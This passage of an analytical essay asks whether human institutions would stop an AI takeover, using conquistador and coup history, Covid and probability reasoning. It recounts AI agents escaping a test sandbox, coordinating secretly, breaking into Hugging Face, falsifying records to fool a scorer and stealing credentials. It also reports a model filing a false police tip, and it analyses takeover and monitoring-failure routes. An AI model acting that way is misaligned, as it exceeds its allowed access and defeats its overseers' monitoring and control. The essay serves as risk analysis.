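In these examples, the hospital and the trading firm become dependent on AI by doing their ordinary jobs well, without anyone defeating them. Someone who asks for a concrete scenario can therefore be right that institutions are competent but wrong that they would stop a takeover, because the institutions might not be trying to stop it.

### The argument from checkpoints

Swoboda and colleagues develop "humans would simply stop it" into an argument. They suppose that humans must pass several checkpoints before a superintelligence can threaten humanity. People have to build it, give up control of the resources it needs, fully automate the economy, grant it access to weapons of mass destruction, and lose the ability to shut it down. On this argument, humans can prevent the catastrophe because they can intervene at every checkpoint.

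The argument's formal conclusion is only that humans can prevent a takeover, which hardly anyone denies. It becomes reassuring if you add that they probably would. If a takeover had to pass five independent checkpoints, each with an even chance of stopping it, it would get past all five only about 3 percent of the time (0.5^5). Even fairly mediocre institutions could therefore keep people safe. This is a much better case for the asker than the claim that institutions are unbeatable.

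The weakness of this argument is its assumption that the checkpoints are independent. If governments fail to act at one checkpoint because they can't agree that the danger is real, they will probably fail at the next for the same reason. If the same disagreement decided all five, the takeover would get past them about half the time. The true figure presumably lies between that and the figure for independent checkpoints, depending on how many of them really are independent.

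Swoboda and colleagues themselves reject the checkpoints that come after a superintelligence exists, because they think the argument underestimates what such a system could do. They say it could make money in financial markets, manipulate public opinion, get into military networks on its own and keep backups of itself. They base this partly on Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which covers virtually all domains of interest and, on their reading, includes persuasion and planning. This is the gap reply again, and it relies on a definition so broad that it already implies the superintelligence would win.

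They also discuss the neuroscientist and AI researcher Blake Richards and his colleagues, who argued in 2023 that a superintelligence would try to preserve humanity because it would need people to supply energy and computer chips. This is a reason to doubt that extinction would come early, but only a weak reason to doubt that a takeover would happen.

Swoboda and colleagues think the most promising checkpoint is the one before anyone builds a superintelligence. Steven Pinker's advice about a malevolent and tamperproof Doomsday Computer was not to build one. Swoboda and colleagues answer that developers may not recognise a dangerous system in advance and may not cooperate to stop it from being built. When the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading AI company joined. This point is about institutions and requires no assumption about how clever the AI would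 be. However, it shows only that companies will not give up a profitable product because of a risk they dispute, not what they or their governments would do about an AI that had attacked them.

### Askers who never thought institutions were unbeatable

The overrating reply assumes a belief that many askers don't hold. For example, Archer (2026) grants in *So AI Is Going to Kill Us All. How, Exactly?* that a vastly smarter AI has decided to kill everyone, and doubts only that it could reach all eight billion people.

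A Fortune reporter (2026) had a different complaint, that Jacob Coxon's resignation post was vague, with no proof and no examples that the public and regulators could easily act on. The reporter also thought the post brought out the gravity of the situation, so the complaint came from someone who already took the risk seriously and wanted something useful.

A calculation with Bayes' rule illustrates the same point. Someone might start out thinking there is a 1 percent chance that takeover is feasible, and agree that even if it were, a concrete scenario would be missing 80 percent of the time. When no scenario is offered, their estimate falls only to about 0.8 percent. They have treated the missing scenario exactly as the overrating reply recommends, and they are still almost sure that takeover is impossible because they were almost sure at the start.

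The best answer is to ask why they started at 1 percent. If it is because nobody has ever taken over the world, they may be relying on institutions after all, since institutions helped stop the people who tried. They may also be relying on limits that applied only to those people, who each had one body and needed allies who could betray them. But if it is because factories and armies are hard to acquire, or because the world is too large and varied for anyone to control, the overrating reply doesn't address their reason. I think this objection stands, so the reply works against fewer people than those who give it often assume.

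### Secret societies and other vague enemies

Another objection is that the reasoning proves too much. Suppose someone warns that a secret society is about to take over the world. When you ask how, they can't say, but they reply that you overrate human institutions. Someone warning about hostile aliens or demons could give the same reply, and an argument that can defend a warning about any imaginary enemy looks worthless.

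The reply does apply to the secret society, but it adds very little support for the claim that the society could take over. A competent conspiracy would keep its plan secret, so the lack of a known plan is weak evidence against it. If you began with a 1 in 10,000 chance that the society could take over, your estimate should stay about the same. You dismiss the story because you have no good reason to believe that the society exists or has remarkable powers, and the reply doesn't provide one.

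The case of AI differs because some of the story has independent support. As Soares points out to Bateman, leading companies openly say they are trying to build AI that is smarter than any human. AI agents have also already broken into other organisations' computers. These facts are evidence that somebody may build the opponent and that it may misbehave, but they are much weaker evidence that it could beat the world's governments. Anyone who relies on the overrating reply to establish that last step is arguing just like the believer in the secret society.

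The objection also applies to anyone who would never count missing scenarios as evidence, however long people searched for them. The 80 percent in the example can't stay fixed as the search continues. Suppose five teams searched independently for a convincing scenario, each with an 80 percent chance of finding none if takeover were feasible and a 98 percent chance if it were not. If all five failed, the original 30 percent probability that takeover is feasible would fall to about 13 percent.

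Real searches aren't independent, because the people involved share ideas and the same sceptics judge the results, so repeated failure should still lower the estimate, but by less than this. A defender of the overrating reply who would stay at 26 percent no matter how many serious and well-judged attempts failed is no longer treating the question as one about evidence.

### Correcting a mistake does not show that takeover is likely

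Someone who demands a concrete takeover scenario can be wrong about what the lack of one shows and still be right that takeover won't happen. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* separates the claim that superhuman systems could take control of the future from the claims about their goals. The reply that the question overrates human institutions applies only to the first claim.

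In the worked example, a successful reply leaves the chance that takeover is feasible at 26 percent, slightly lower than where it began. The reply cannot raise the chance above 30 percent. That would require positive evidence, such as a convincing scenario or a record of institutions losing to comparable opponents.

The MIRI essay tries to go further, arguing that at no point in the story would it be reasonable to predict that people will slow the AI down or take it offline, unless they first create ways of coordinating that don't exist today. Correcting the optimists' reasoning can't establish this forecast about institutions. The essay supports it largely by asking readers to imagine a crisis and use their intuition to judge what would happen next. What they imagine will depend on what they already think of governments.

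The essay criticises optimists for treating a possible outcome as the expected one, and the same test applies to the argument about institutions. Institutions could fail to notice, agree and act, but someone who expects them to fail needs evidence about how often they do.

### Underrating humans

People who write about takeover can make the opposite mistake of imagining that humans do nothing while the AI does everything right. In Swoboda and colleagues' list of what a superintelligence might do, for example, the AI trades successfully, persuades the public, gets into military networks and prepares for a shutdown before anyone attempts one. Each step is possible, but no human responds and none of the AI's plans goes wrong. Answering that the AI would simply anticipate human resistance is no better than answering that humans would simply stop the AI.

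In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, Nielsen (2023) recalls growing up worried about overpopulation, the ozone hole and many other dangers, then noticing in his twenties that many of the worst predictions had not come true. An international treaty, the Montreal Protocol, largely dealt with the ozone hole, while birth control, urbanisation and better food production eased most of the fear about population. He concluded that there is often "a type of hubris in pessimism", in which people confuse not knowing a solution with there being none.

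Inferring from a missing defence plan that no defence would work repeats the asker's mistake of inferring from a missing attack plan that no attack would work. If a missing attack plan is weak evidence, anyone who replies that the question overrates human institutions has to accept that a missing defence plan is weak evidence too, because the people who would have to stop a takeover may also find methods that nobody has described yet.

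But ozone depletion involved no intelligent adversary, and countries had years to negotiate. Nielsen doesn't find his own examples reassuring enough. He hoped for decades that unexpected progress would make the worry about superintelligence obsolete, but he now thinks the problem is rapidly getting worse.

Bateman offered a reason for optimism that better fits an active opponent. When humans rose to dominate the planet, no smarter species was watching them and able to interfere. An AI would have to take over while an established competitor watched it closely, ready to stop it. Soares agreed that this improves humanity's chances, but not by much, because the first attempt to control an AI capable of taking over has to work.

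His answer is strongest for an AI that is past that threshold. Below it, a failed escape does little harm and can teach people a lot, so they may learn from many failed attempts before an AI past the threshold makes one. Soares says people have already seen AIs make apparent escape attempts in laboratory tests, and the companies have carried on regardless. In his account, people study the warning signs as they go, so they are neither passive nor helpless. Whether that would be enough depends partly on how well institutions learn from attacks they survive.

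## How human institutions have fared against capable opponents

Past cases offer evidence on whether human institutions reliably stop capable opponents, but those opponents were all weaker than a superintelligence. Small forces have conquered empires, and soldiers have overthrown governments. In 2026, AI agents broke into companies without anyone's permission.

### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo used the oldest of these cases in a 2020 essay for AI Impacts, *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*. He argued that a small force with somewhat better technology and strategy can occasionally conquer a large part of the world within a few years, even if it knows very little about the region at first.

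Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, more than 200,000 in its capital, Tenochtitlan. The emperor received the Spaniards warily. They took him hostage in his own palace and ruled through him. In 1520 the Aztecs rose up and drove the Spaniards out, inflicting heavy losses. Cortés came back in May 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors, and took the city for good.

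Francisco Pizarro reached the Inca empire in 1532 with even fewer men, only 168 soldiers. He told the emperor that he came in peace and seized him at their first meeting. The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand soldiers when he set out to capture the main ports of the Indian Ocean. His opponents sometimes had more cannons than he did, and neither plague nor civil war helped him.

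Kokotajlo doubts that technology explains all this. He thinks that if Cortés had given his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them and gone home, they would not have conquered Mexico, although they would have known the country far better. He guesses that the invaders also had better strategy and diplomacy because they had done this kind of thing before and their victims had not. He argues that an AI takeover might need no new weapons, only an AI about as cunning relative to its opponents as Cortés was to his.

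He also denies picking only the successes, pointing out that the Aztec and Inca empires, the two largest in the Americas, both fell. This is a fair answer for the large empires, but conquerors failed elsewhere. Afonso failed to take Aden in 1513, which left the Red Sea trade route open to his rivals. In southern Chile, the Mapuche, who had no emperor to take hostage, took up horses, killed the Spanish governor Pedro de Valdivia in 1553 and fought on until Spain recognised their independence in 1641.

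### Disease and local allies

Readers of the essay objected that it left out the main cause. Matthew Barnett, citing historians including Alfred Crosby and Jared Diamond, argued that European diseases destroyed these societies and that strategy had little to do with it. Smallpox had already killed the Inca emperor Huayna Capac and his heir, and their deaths set off the civil war that Pizarro found when he arrived. Barnett also pointed out that Europeans failed to conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, although many African states were no better armed than the Incas.

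Kokotajlo replied with a rough calculation that if a small force can conquer a region with 10,000 times its numbers, and disease had already killed nine in ten people there, the survivors still outnumbered the force 1,000 to one, which is nearly as alarming. Barnett answered that a state that loses 90 percent of its people loses far more than 90 percent of its strength, because its chain of command breaks down too.

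Smallpox reached the Aztecs after Cortés had already captured the emperor and found allies, so it can't explain how he got that far, though it probably helped him win the final siege. In Peru, smallpox came before the conquest, so Pizarro's success is weak evidence about what a few men could do to an empire in good order. Cortés's is somewhat better evidence. Kokotajlo at first limited his conclusion to "times of chaos & disruption", but withdrew that caveat after reading three long history books. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he again reported that his overall opinion had not changed.

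The local allies matter more for AI takeover. By Kokotajlo's figures, at least 80 native warriors fought beside each Spaniard in the final assault. *The Aztec Empire*, a student history article by Gardiner, treats the empire's fall as a case of hegemony and defection, and warns that Spanish writers presented their own project as a just war. Their accounts make it easy to forget that native warriors did most of the fighting. It is fairer to say that local states and the Spanish overthrew the Aztecs as a coalition, and that the Spanish, its smallest partner, then broke their treaties and took control of everyone.

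On this reading, Cortés prevailed mainly by getting the institutions of Mexico to overpower one another. Kokotajlo draws a similar lesson. He suggests we could imagine humans with AI advisers defeating other humans, and the advisers somehow ending up in charge, rather than humans fighting robots.

The Incas also learned how to beat Spanish soldiers, but by then the Spanish held the capital, Cuzco, and commanded many Inca troops. A few years after Pizarro's arrival, his puppet ruler Manco Inca escaped and led a revolt that wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements. He couldn't retake Cuzco, and his followers drifted away. The Spanish did not fully control the region until 1572, forty years after they had seized the emperor.

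### Coups and the people who have to obey

Coups provide a much larger sample. *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne 2011) lists 457 attempts, of which 227 (49.7 percent) succeeded. It defines a coup attempt as an open, illegal attempt by the military or other elites within the state to unseat the head of government or state. An attempt succeeds if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. The definition of success on the dataset's current page also includes holding power through agents, which would cover ruling through a puppet.

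Governments resist coups better than losing half the time suggests, because plotters who expect to lose usually don't try, and security services arrest others before they can. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, a separate count at the University of Illinois, lists 1,161 coup events, including 472 realised coups and 408 failed attempts. The success rate is 54 percent if only coups that got under way are counted, but 41 percent across all the events listed, which also include conspiracies. Counting plots that nobody discovered would lower it further.

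Successful coups have also become rarer. *Leadership Transitions and Survival* reports that Powell and Thyne's data now include 245 removals by coup from 1950 to 2024. If the earlier figure still stands, only 18 of these happened from 2011 to 2024, or 1.3 a year, compared with 3.7 a year before. The comparison is rough because the compilers revise the dataset, and it can't show whether governments got better at stopping coups or fewer people wanted to attempt them.

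All of these attackers were by definition insiders, with rank, troops and a right to enter the building, which a rogue AI might lack. Even those advantages may not be enough. In August 1991, the Soviet vice-president, prime minister, defence minister and head of the KGB detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. Formally, they controlled nearly everything. But Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, called on soldiers to disobey, elite units would not storm the parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

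The plotters failed because they needed thousands of people to follow orders, and too many didn't. An AI giving orders to human soldiers would face the same problem and have even less claim to be obeyed. This protection weakens if armies and ministries replace those soldiers and officials with AI systems, since copies of one model may all make the same decision.

Holding one government for seven days is also much less than an irreversible takeover. The coup figures show that insiders can often capture the top of a state, but nobody in the data tried to capture many states at once, so the figures don't show that anyone could.

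### Covid-19 and the cost of waiting

The Covid-19 virus spread quickly but could not plan or lie, and governments had to act against it before they knew how bad it would be. In November 2025, the official UK Covid-19 Inquiry published its findings on political decisions, which described the response of the country's four governments as "too little, too late".

Ministers had reports of the outbreak in China from January 2020, but the national lockdown did not begin until 23 March. The inquiry called February a lost month. Using modelling, it estimated that locking down a week earlier would have reduced first-wave deaths in England by about 23,000, or 48 percent. It also thought that earlier, milder measures might have made a lockdown shorter or even unnecessary. The modelled figure is uncertain, and ministers knew less in early March than the inquiry did five years later. Still, most of the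 delay came after they had enough information to justify doing more.

The government then made a similar mistake in the autumn. On 21 September its scientific advisers recommended a short lockdown for England, but the next national lockdown did not start until 5 November. Having survived the first wave did not, by itself, make the government respond faster to the second.

Other institutions did much better. Scientists in China published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and a British hospital gave the first dose of an approved vaccine outside a trial on 8 December. Developing, testing and approving a vaccine in under eleven months was far quicker than almost anyone had managed before. Britain's institutions were slow to make an unpopular decision but fast at a technical job with a clear goal. A defence against AI would probably require both kinds of work, and the unpopular decision,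 such as whether to switch off a useful system, might have to come first.

This case suggests that governments can act dangerously late even when nobody is trying to mislead them. It is not evidence of how they would cope with a deceptive opponent.

### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

The July 2026 incident is more relevant, because the attackers were AI agents and no human told them to attack. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to test how well two models could find and exploit security flaws. The agents were supposed to work separately, without internet access. Some of their tasks were impossible, so they looked for ways to cheat.

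In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined about 1,300 records of what the agents did and thought. Two of the researchers work at METR and one at Redwood Research, both of which study the risks of advanced AI. The researchers found that roughly 1,200 agents had met on an improvised message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mainly hoping to learn how the test was scored.

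OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 and Hugging Face's own disclosure make it possible to set the attack beside the response:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | How people responded |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet without permission and left each other messages | An internal OpenAI team noticed around this time, but the message board stayed in use |
| 27 June | Probed the research network | A monitoring tool raised an alarm, and on-call staff decided the test need not stop |
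| 4–7 July | Overloaded a shared software store they had taken control of | OpenAI took it offline, closed the gaps it had found and resumed testing |
| 8 July | Found a new way to exchange messages and reach the internet | OpenAI did not detect this at the time |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the break-in and disclosed it on 16 July |
| 17 July | | OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
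| 19–20 July | Gained administrator control of part of OpenAI's cloud systems | OpenAI responded to an alarm, stopped the tests and discovered its link to the earlier break-in |

OpenAI stopped the tests 55 days after the activity of 26 May and 23 days after the June alarm. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that by then the agents had been able to read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring. In early July, the people in charge of incident response did not understand that the agents were using a message board, or why this mattered. They fixed the flaw they could see, and the agents were back online within two days of the restart.

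Willison (2026) explains in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered its own role when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them. The two companies had been investigating the same attack, each from its own side, and OpenAI had not made the connection by following the agents' trail to Hugging Face.

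Wijk and colleagues found that activity against Hugging Face fell sharply on 12 July, mostly because many of the agents' test runs had ended, including those of every central coordinator the investigators identified. The agents also weren't finding what they wanted. The defenders therefore weren't the main reason the attack lost momentum, and an attacker that kept running and wanted lasting control would have been much harder to deal with.

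But the agents were not seriously trying to hide from people. They experimented with falsifying records of their actions in about 7 percent of the records examined, though the reasoning that the investigators read was about fooling the automatic scorer. That OpenAI still took weeks to understand the activity supports the claim that institutions are easier to defeat than people assume.

Hugging Face did considerably better. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how AI tools sorted the company's security alerts and helped to flag the break-in. Staff then used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than the usual days. Before they knew who had attacked them, they revoked the stolen credentials, rebuilt the affected machines and closed the original security gap.

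The investigators first tried commercial AI models, which unexpectedly refused to analyse the attack because their safety filters couldn't tell an investigator from an intruder. The investigators then switched to GLM-5.2, which they could run on their own computers. Humans did have powerful AI of their own, as Barak and Edelman predicted, but some of it was unavailable in an emergency. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that the AI they used had misled them. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read records too long for any human, and copies of that model had taken part in the attack.

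OpenAI also had a better system for detecting the attack than the one it was using. After the incident, it took the automatic review system it normally applies to products and ran it on records of the attack. The system would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. The failure therefore came partly from OpenAI's choice of where to use its monitoring, which is easier to fix than having no way to catch such agents.

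On 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created and shut down 311 places where they exchanged messages. Five days later, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI would restrict network access during testing and alert staff within 30 minutes of a problem. Because the intruders had moved through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend, Hugging Face changed its alert system so that serious warnings reach someone within minutes on any day.

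A much smaller case that same July went unnoticed for longer. During Anthropic's testing and internal use of its models, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune and The Business Times covered the episode in October, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The tip was marked as spam, so it did little harm. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. A single message is easier to miss than 70,000, but the delay shows that an AI developer can fail for weeks to notice what its model has done to somebody outside the company.

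### A five-hour attack and a worldwide repair

Whether a response is fast enough depends on the speed of the attack. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke through in every completed run without human help. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the newer model succeeded in all 12 of its runs.

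AISI had not planted a way in. In April, the best result had been a first success against a small, weakly defended network, so the improvement took about eight months. Five hours is much less than OpenAI needed to understand what its agents were doing in July. A company whose staff check their alerts on Monday morning could lose a whole network over a weekend.

However, the test was easier than a real attack in important ways. A setup error gave the models extra access at the start, AISI had switched off their safeguards against hacking, and nobody was defending the network. The result therefore shows what these models can do to good security when nobody is watching, but not how often a security team would catch them, which is the figure most relevant to the dispute about institutions. In response to the result, the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cybersecurity authority,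 told organisations to reassess how well they could withstand an attack.

In October, defenders faced a real emergency on a far larger scale. PHP, a programming language used by about 70 percent of websites, had two flaws that could let attackers run their own code on a server without logging in. Security researchers had found them in audits that used AI models, but word of the flaws leaked before a fix was ready. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) collected accounts of the response as it unfolded. Amazon traced one attempted attack to 17 October, and PHP's developers released the fixes on 21 October. Meanwhile, some operators took their websites offline.

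Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, pointed out that attackers had at least four days' head start. Many servers also ran outdated versions of PHP. Kerner (2026), in *PHP2Shell explained*, described people worldwide installing the patches in large numbers. No authority could order them to. The response depended on volunteers, hosting companies and site owners, many of whom had never dealt with one another.

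Sources disagree about what attackers did next. Arghire wrote on 22 October that "mass activity" had begun shortly after the fixes came out. A few days later, SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* was less alarming, and by 26 October the confirmed successful attacks were on a researcher's decoy servers. Both accounts could be right if the early activity was mostly people searching for vulnerable sites. Some intruders may also have got in quietly and waited, which reports from October would not show.

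In November, after the repair, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) reported another flaw that reopened a similar route. Even so, the episode is probably the best recent evidence that institutions do well under pressure. A flaw in most of the world's websites leaked early, when many people had capable AI, and the widespread damage that many had feared had not appeared by late October. The defenders could all install the same repair, which helped a great deal. There may be no such shared repair for an AI that has already copied itself or won over some of the people who would have to remove it.

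### One institution or all of them

Most of these attackers beat only one institution or a few. Hugging Face caught a break-in that OpenAI had missed, because it had separate staff, separate alarms and its own reasons to care. Such independence is an obstacle to takeover, since an AI would have to defeat or deceive many organisations with different blind spots. But organisations can lose this protection when they depend on the same technology. When most websites run PHP, one flaw in it can threaten all of those sites, and a flaw in one AI model would pose a similar threat if most security teams relied on it.

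Defeating every institution is hard partly because the survivors learn from the early losers and combine against the attacker. In October 1806, Napoleon's troops destroyed much of the Prussian army at Jena and Auerstedt and entered Berlin about two weeks later. Prussia then reformed its army, partly by copying the French. Napoleon could beat almost any one of his opponents alone, but in 1813 Prussia, Russia, Austria and Sweden defeated him together at Leipzig.

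The Aztecs' neighbours joined forces too, but with the invader. They already hated the empire and thought they could use Cortés against it. The comparison suggests that institutions resist a common enemy well when they agree who the enemy is. An AI could prevent that agreement by offering some governments or companies an advantage over their rivals, and it wouldn't need to deceive them about those rivals.

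### Surprise, long contests and human allies

Surprise helped the attackers in several of these cases, but most of the defenders saw their opponent and misjudged what it was or what it could do. The Aztec and Inca emperors had met the men who captured them. British ministers knew about the virus in January, and OpenAI's staff looked at the message board in June. Better detection would not have been enough in any of these cases unless someone understood the warning and had the authority to act on it.

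More time usually helped the defenders if they kept the means to fight back. Prussia had seven years, and vaccine makers had most of a year. Manco Inca learned how to destroy Spanish columns, but only after the Spanish had taken the capital. AI agents can also learn during a long contest. OpenAI's agents lost their first message board in early July and had built another by 8 July, so a defender who fixes one gap at a time may not be catching up.

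The attackers who gained lasting political control all had many people working for them. Cortés had tens of thousands of allied warriors, Pizarro had Inca generals, and successful coup plotters had soldiers who obeyed them. The OpenAI agents had no human allies and took over computers, which people could switch off. No attacker in this record gained control of a state without human help, let alone control of every state.

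An AI might still get such help by paying people, persuading them or serving a faction that wants to win. It might also need fewer helpers if institutions had already given it the kind of access that coup plotters have through their rank. Cotra's scenario, in which AI systems turn on governments that rely on them, is closer to a coup than to a foreign conquest, and coups have succeeded about half the time.

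## What detail does to the probability of a scenario

A writer could combine pieces of that history into a takeover scenario in which AI agents escape monitoring inside a company, a political faction gives them access in return for help, and an army becomes unable to function without them. Each added detail makes the story easier to believe but lowers the probability that all of it will happen.

Adding detail to a scenario makes it less likely, because two things can't happen together more often than either one happens. In symbols, P(A and B) ≤ P(A). If there is a 10 percent chance that AI agents gain control of a company, the chance that they do so with a political faction's help is at most 10 percent and probably much lower.

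### Linda the bank teller

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested whether people follow this rule. They described Linda, a woman who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 students whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The second answer can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Yet 85 percent of the students chose it.

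The students may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist, so the psychologists had another 119 students rate the probability of each statement separately. Of these, 82 percent still rated the longer one higher. When the psychologists changed the shorter statement to say that Linda was a bank teller "whether or not" she was a feminist, 57 percent of a further group made the mistake. Training helped, but 36 percent of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses still got it wrong. People seemed to be judging how well each description fitted Linda, who sounds much more like a feminist than a bank teller.

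The same thing happens with forecasts. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance of both that suspension and a Russian invasion of Poland. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for both events.

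Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to ask how likely the suspension would be if Russia invaded, and that this higher figure raises their estimate. Readers of a takeover scenario can easily do the same. Each step looks likely given the one before, so the whole story feels about as likely as a typical step. But a story with ten steps, each 90 percent likely given the earlier ones, is only about 35 percent likely.

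Yudkowsky drew a practical lesson from these experiments in his 2007 essay "Burdensome Details". He advised readers of a story about the future to ask how the author knows each detail. If China breaks an arms agreement in the story, for example, they should ask why it is China and not another country. A detail without evidence of its own makes the forecast less likely to be true, even if it improves the story.

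In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, Marcus uses the Linda result to criticize *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and several colleagues published in 2025. Its darker version ends with AI replacing humanity. Marcus grants that the scenario is vivid and well written, but thinks it relies on storytelling where it should have relied on forecasting. He supposes that it requires eight unlikely things to happen, gives each a 5 percent chance, and treats them as independent "for simplicity". Their combined probability is 0.05^8, or about 4 in 100 billion, and he concludes that he is far more likely to be hit by an asteroid.

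Marcus is right that nobody should expect that exact story. But any very specific outcome is improbable. The chance of being dealt a particular 13-card hand at bridge is about 1 in 635 billion, which is smaller than Marcus's figure, yet every player gets such a hand on every deal. To show that takeover in general is unlikely, he would need eight conditions that every takeover requires. Some of his conditions come close, such as machines having drives of their own. Others, such as a particular breakthrough in how models store their thoughts, could fail without preventing a takeover by some other path. Marcus himself says that if one of the longshots fails to arrive on time, the timeline moves back.

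One of the longshots he named was AI agents that truly advance AI research. METR's "Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026" estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. A forecaster who had given this longshot a 5 percent chance should now rethink the other seven probabilities as well.

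### When the short description is the misleading one

The forecasters in Istanbul gave inconsistent answers, but we can't tell from this which group was wrong. Perhaps 0.14 percent was too low because the people who heard nothing about Poland hadn't thought of an invasion, while the detail reminded the other group of a real possibility.

In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can be given different probabilities. Listing the parts of an event generally raises its judged probability, while listing the parts of the alternative lowers it.

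Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested this by describing a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. Half of the doctors divided 100 percent among two named diagnoses and "none of the above", and gave "none of the above" 50 percent on average. The others had a list that named three more diagnoses, including appendicitis. They gave those three and "none of the above" a total of 69 percent, although together these covered the same possibilities as "none of the above" on the short list. The estimate for gastroenteritis, which was on both lists, was 31 percent with the short list and 16 percent with the long one.

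A second experiment is harder to explain than the first, in which the longer list may simply have reminded doctors of diseases they had overlooked. The researchers asked 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv about a man who had just had a heart attack. Each physician estimated the chance of only one of four outcomes: that he would die in hospital, die later within a year, live between one and ten years, or live longer than that. The groups' average estimates were 14, 26, 55 and 69 percent, which add up to 164 percent. The physicians would have known without a reminder that all four outcomes were possible, yet each group overestimated the one it was asked about, compared with its frequency in the medical literature.

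Someone asked about takeover in the abstract may give a low probability because no route comes to mind. They should raise their estimate if a scenario then describes a route they had never considered, but not if it only makes them dwell on something they had already taken into account. Sceptics can lower people's estimates by listing the ways in which people might detect an AI, cut off its money or shut it down.

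Redelmeier and colleagues advised doctors to compare possibilities at similar levels of detail. For AI takeover, this would mean comparing a detailed story in which the takeover succeeds with equally detailed stories in which it fails. No standard correction can replace this comparison. Support theory predicts that people's estimates for an event and its opposite will add up to 100 percent, and medical students' estimates of the heart attack patient's chances of surviving and dying in hospital added up to 99 percent. However, in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues found totals both above and below 100 percent.

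Tversky and Kahneman still thought scenarios could stimulate the imagination, establish that an outcome is feasible, or set bounds on its probability. They warned against relying mainly on scenarios to estimate that probability, partly because people overestimate the chance that a plan made of likely steps will succeed and underestimate the chance that it will fail in one of many unlikely ways.

### Multiplying obstacles and adding up routes

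An outcome is conjunctive if several things must all happen, and disjunctive if any one of several routes is enough. Sceptics usually describe takeover as conjunctive. Steckler accepts that each obstacle to a military takeover could be overcome on its own, but thinks the "compounding unlikelihood" of overcoming all of them makes the worst cases improbable. He gives no number, but the same reasoning implies that an AI with a 50 percent chance of passing each of five independent checkpoints would pass all five about 3 percent of the time.

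People who think takeover is likely describe it more often as disjunctive, meaning that it could happen in any of several ways. Kaj Sotala's 2018 chapter "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk" lists alternatives, such as different ways for an AI to become dangerously capable and to gain autonomy. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) argues similarly for an earlier step, the claim that AI able to do science and engineering would quickly outperform humans. An AI might have an advantage in speed or in mathematical ability, and any one such advantage could be enough.

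Suppose there are ten independent routes to takeover, each with a 3 percent chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.03)^10 = 0.26

Three percent is also roughly the chance of getting past five coin-flip obstacles. A sceptic and a defender could therefore agree about every obstacle on every route and still give estimates of 3 percent and 26 percent, because the sceptic is estimating the chance that one route succeeds and the defender the chance that any of the ten does. The full calculation multiplies the chances of passing each obstacle within a route and then combines the results across routes. Steckler's own analysis follows this structure, since he lists three broad approaches an AI could take and then the obstacles in its way.

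It also matters which outcome you break into parts. Soares (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, puts the chance of ruin above 90 percent and argues that survival, rather than ruin, requires many things to go right. Humanity would need a workable strategy for deploying advanced AI, a solution to technical alignment, and organisations run well enough to use both. If survival required winning five independent coin flips, the chance of ruin would be about 97 percent. Most of Soares's list concerns whether anyone builds a misaligned superintelligence, so his figure isn't an estimate of who would win a contest with one.

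In the standard argument, as AI Impacts sets it out, the claims about the AI systems' goals must all be true, but the claim that the systems could take control needs only one of two routes to work. They might defeat humanity quickly, or they might gradually accumulate the world's power and resources.

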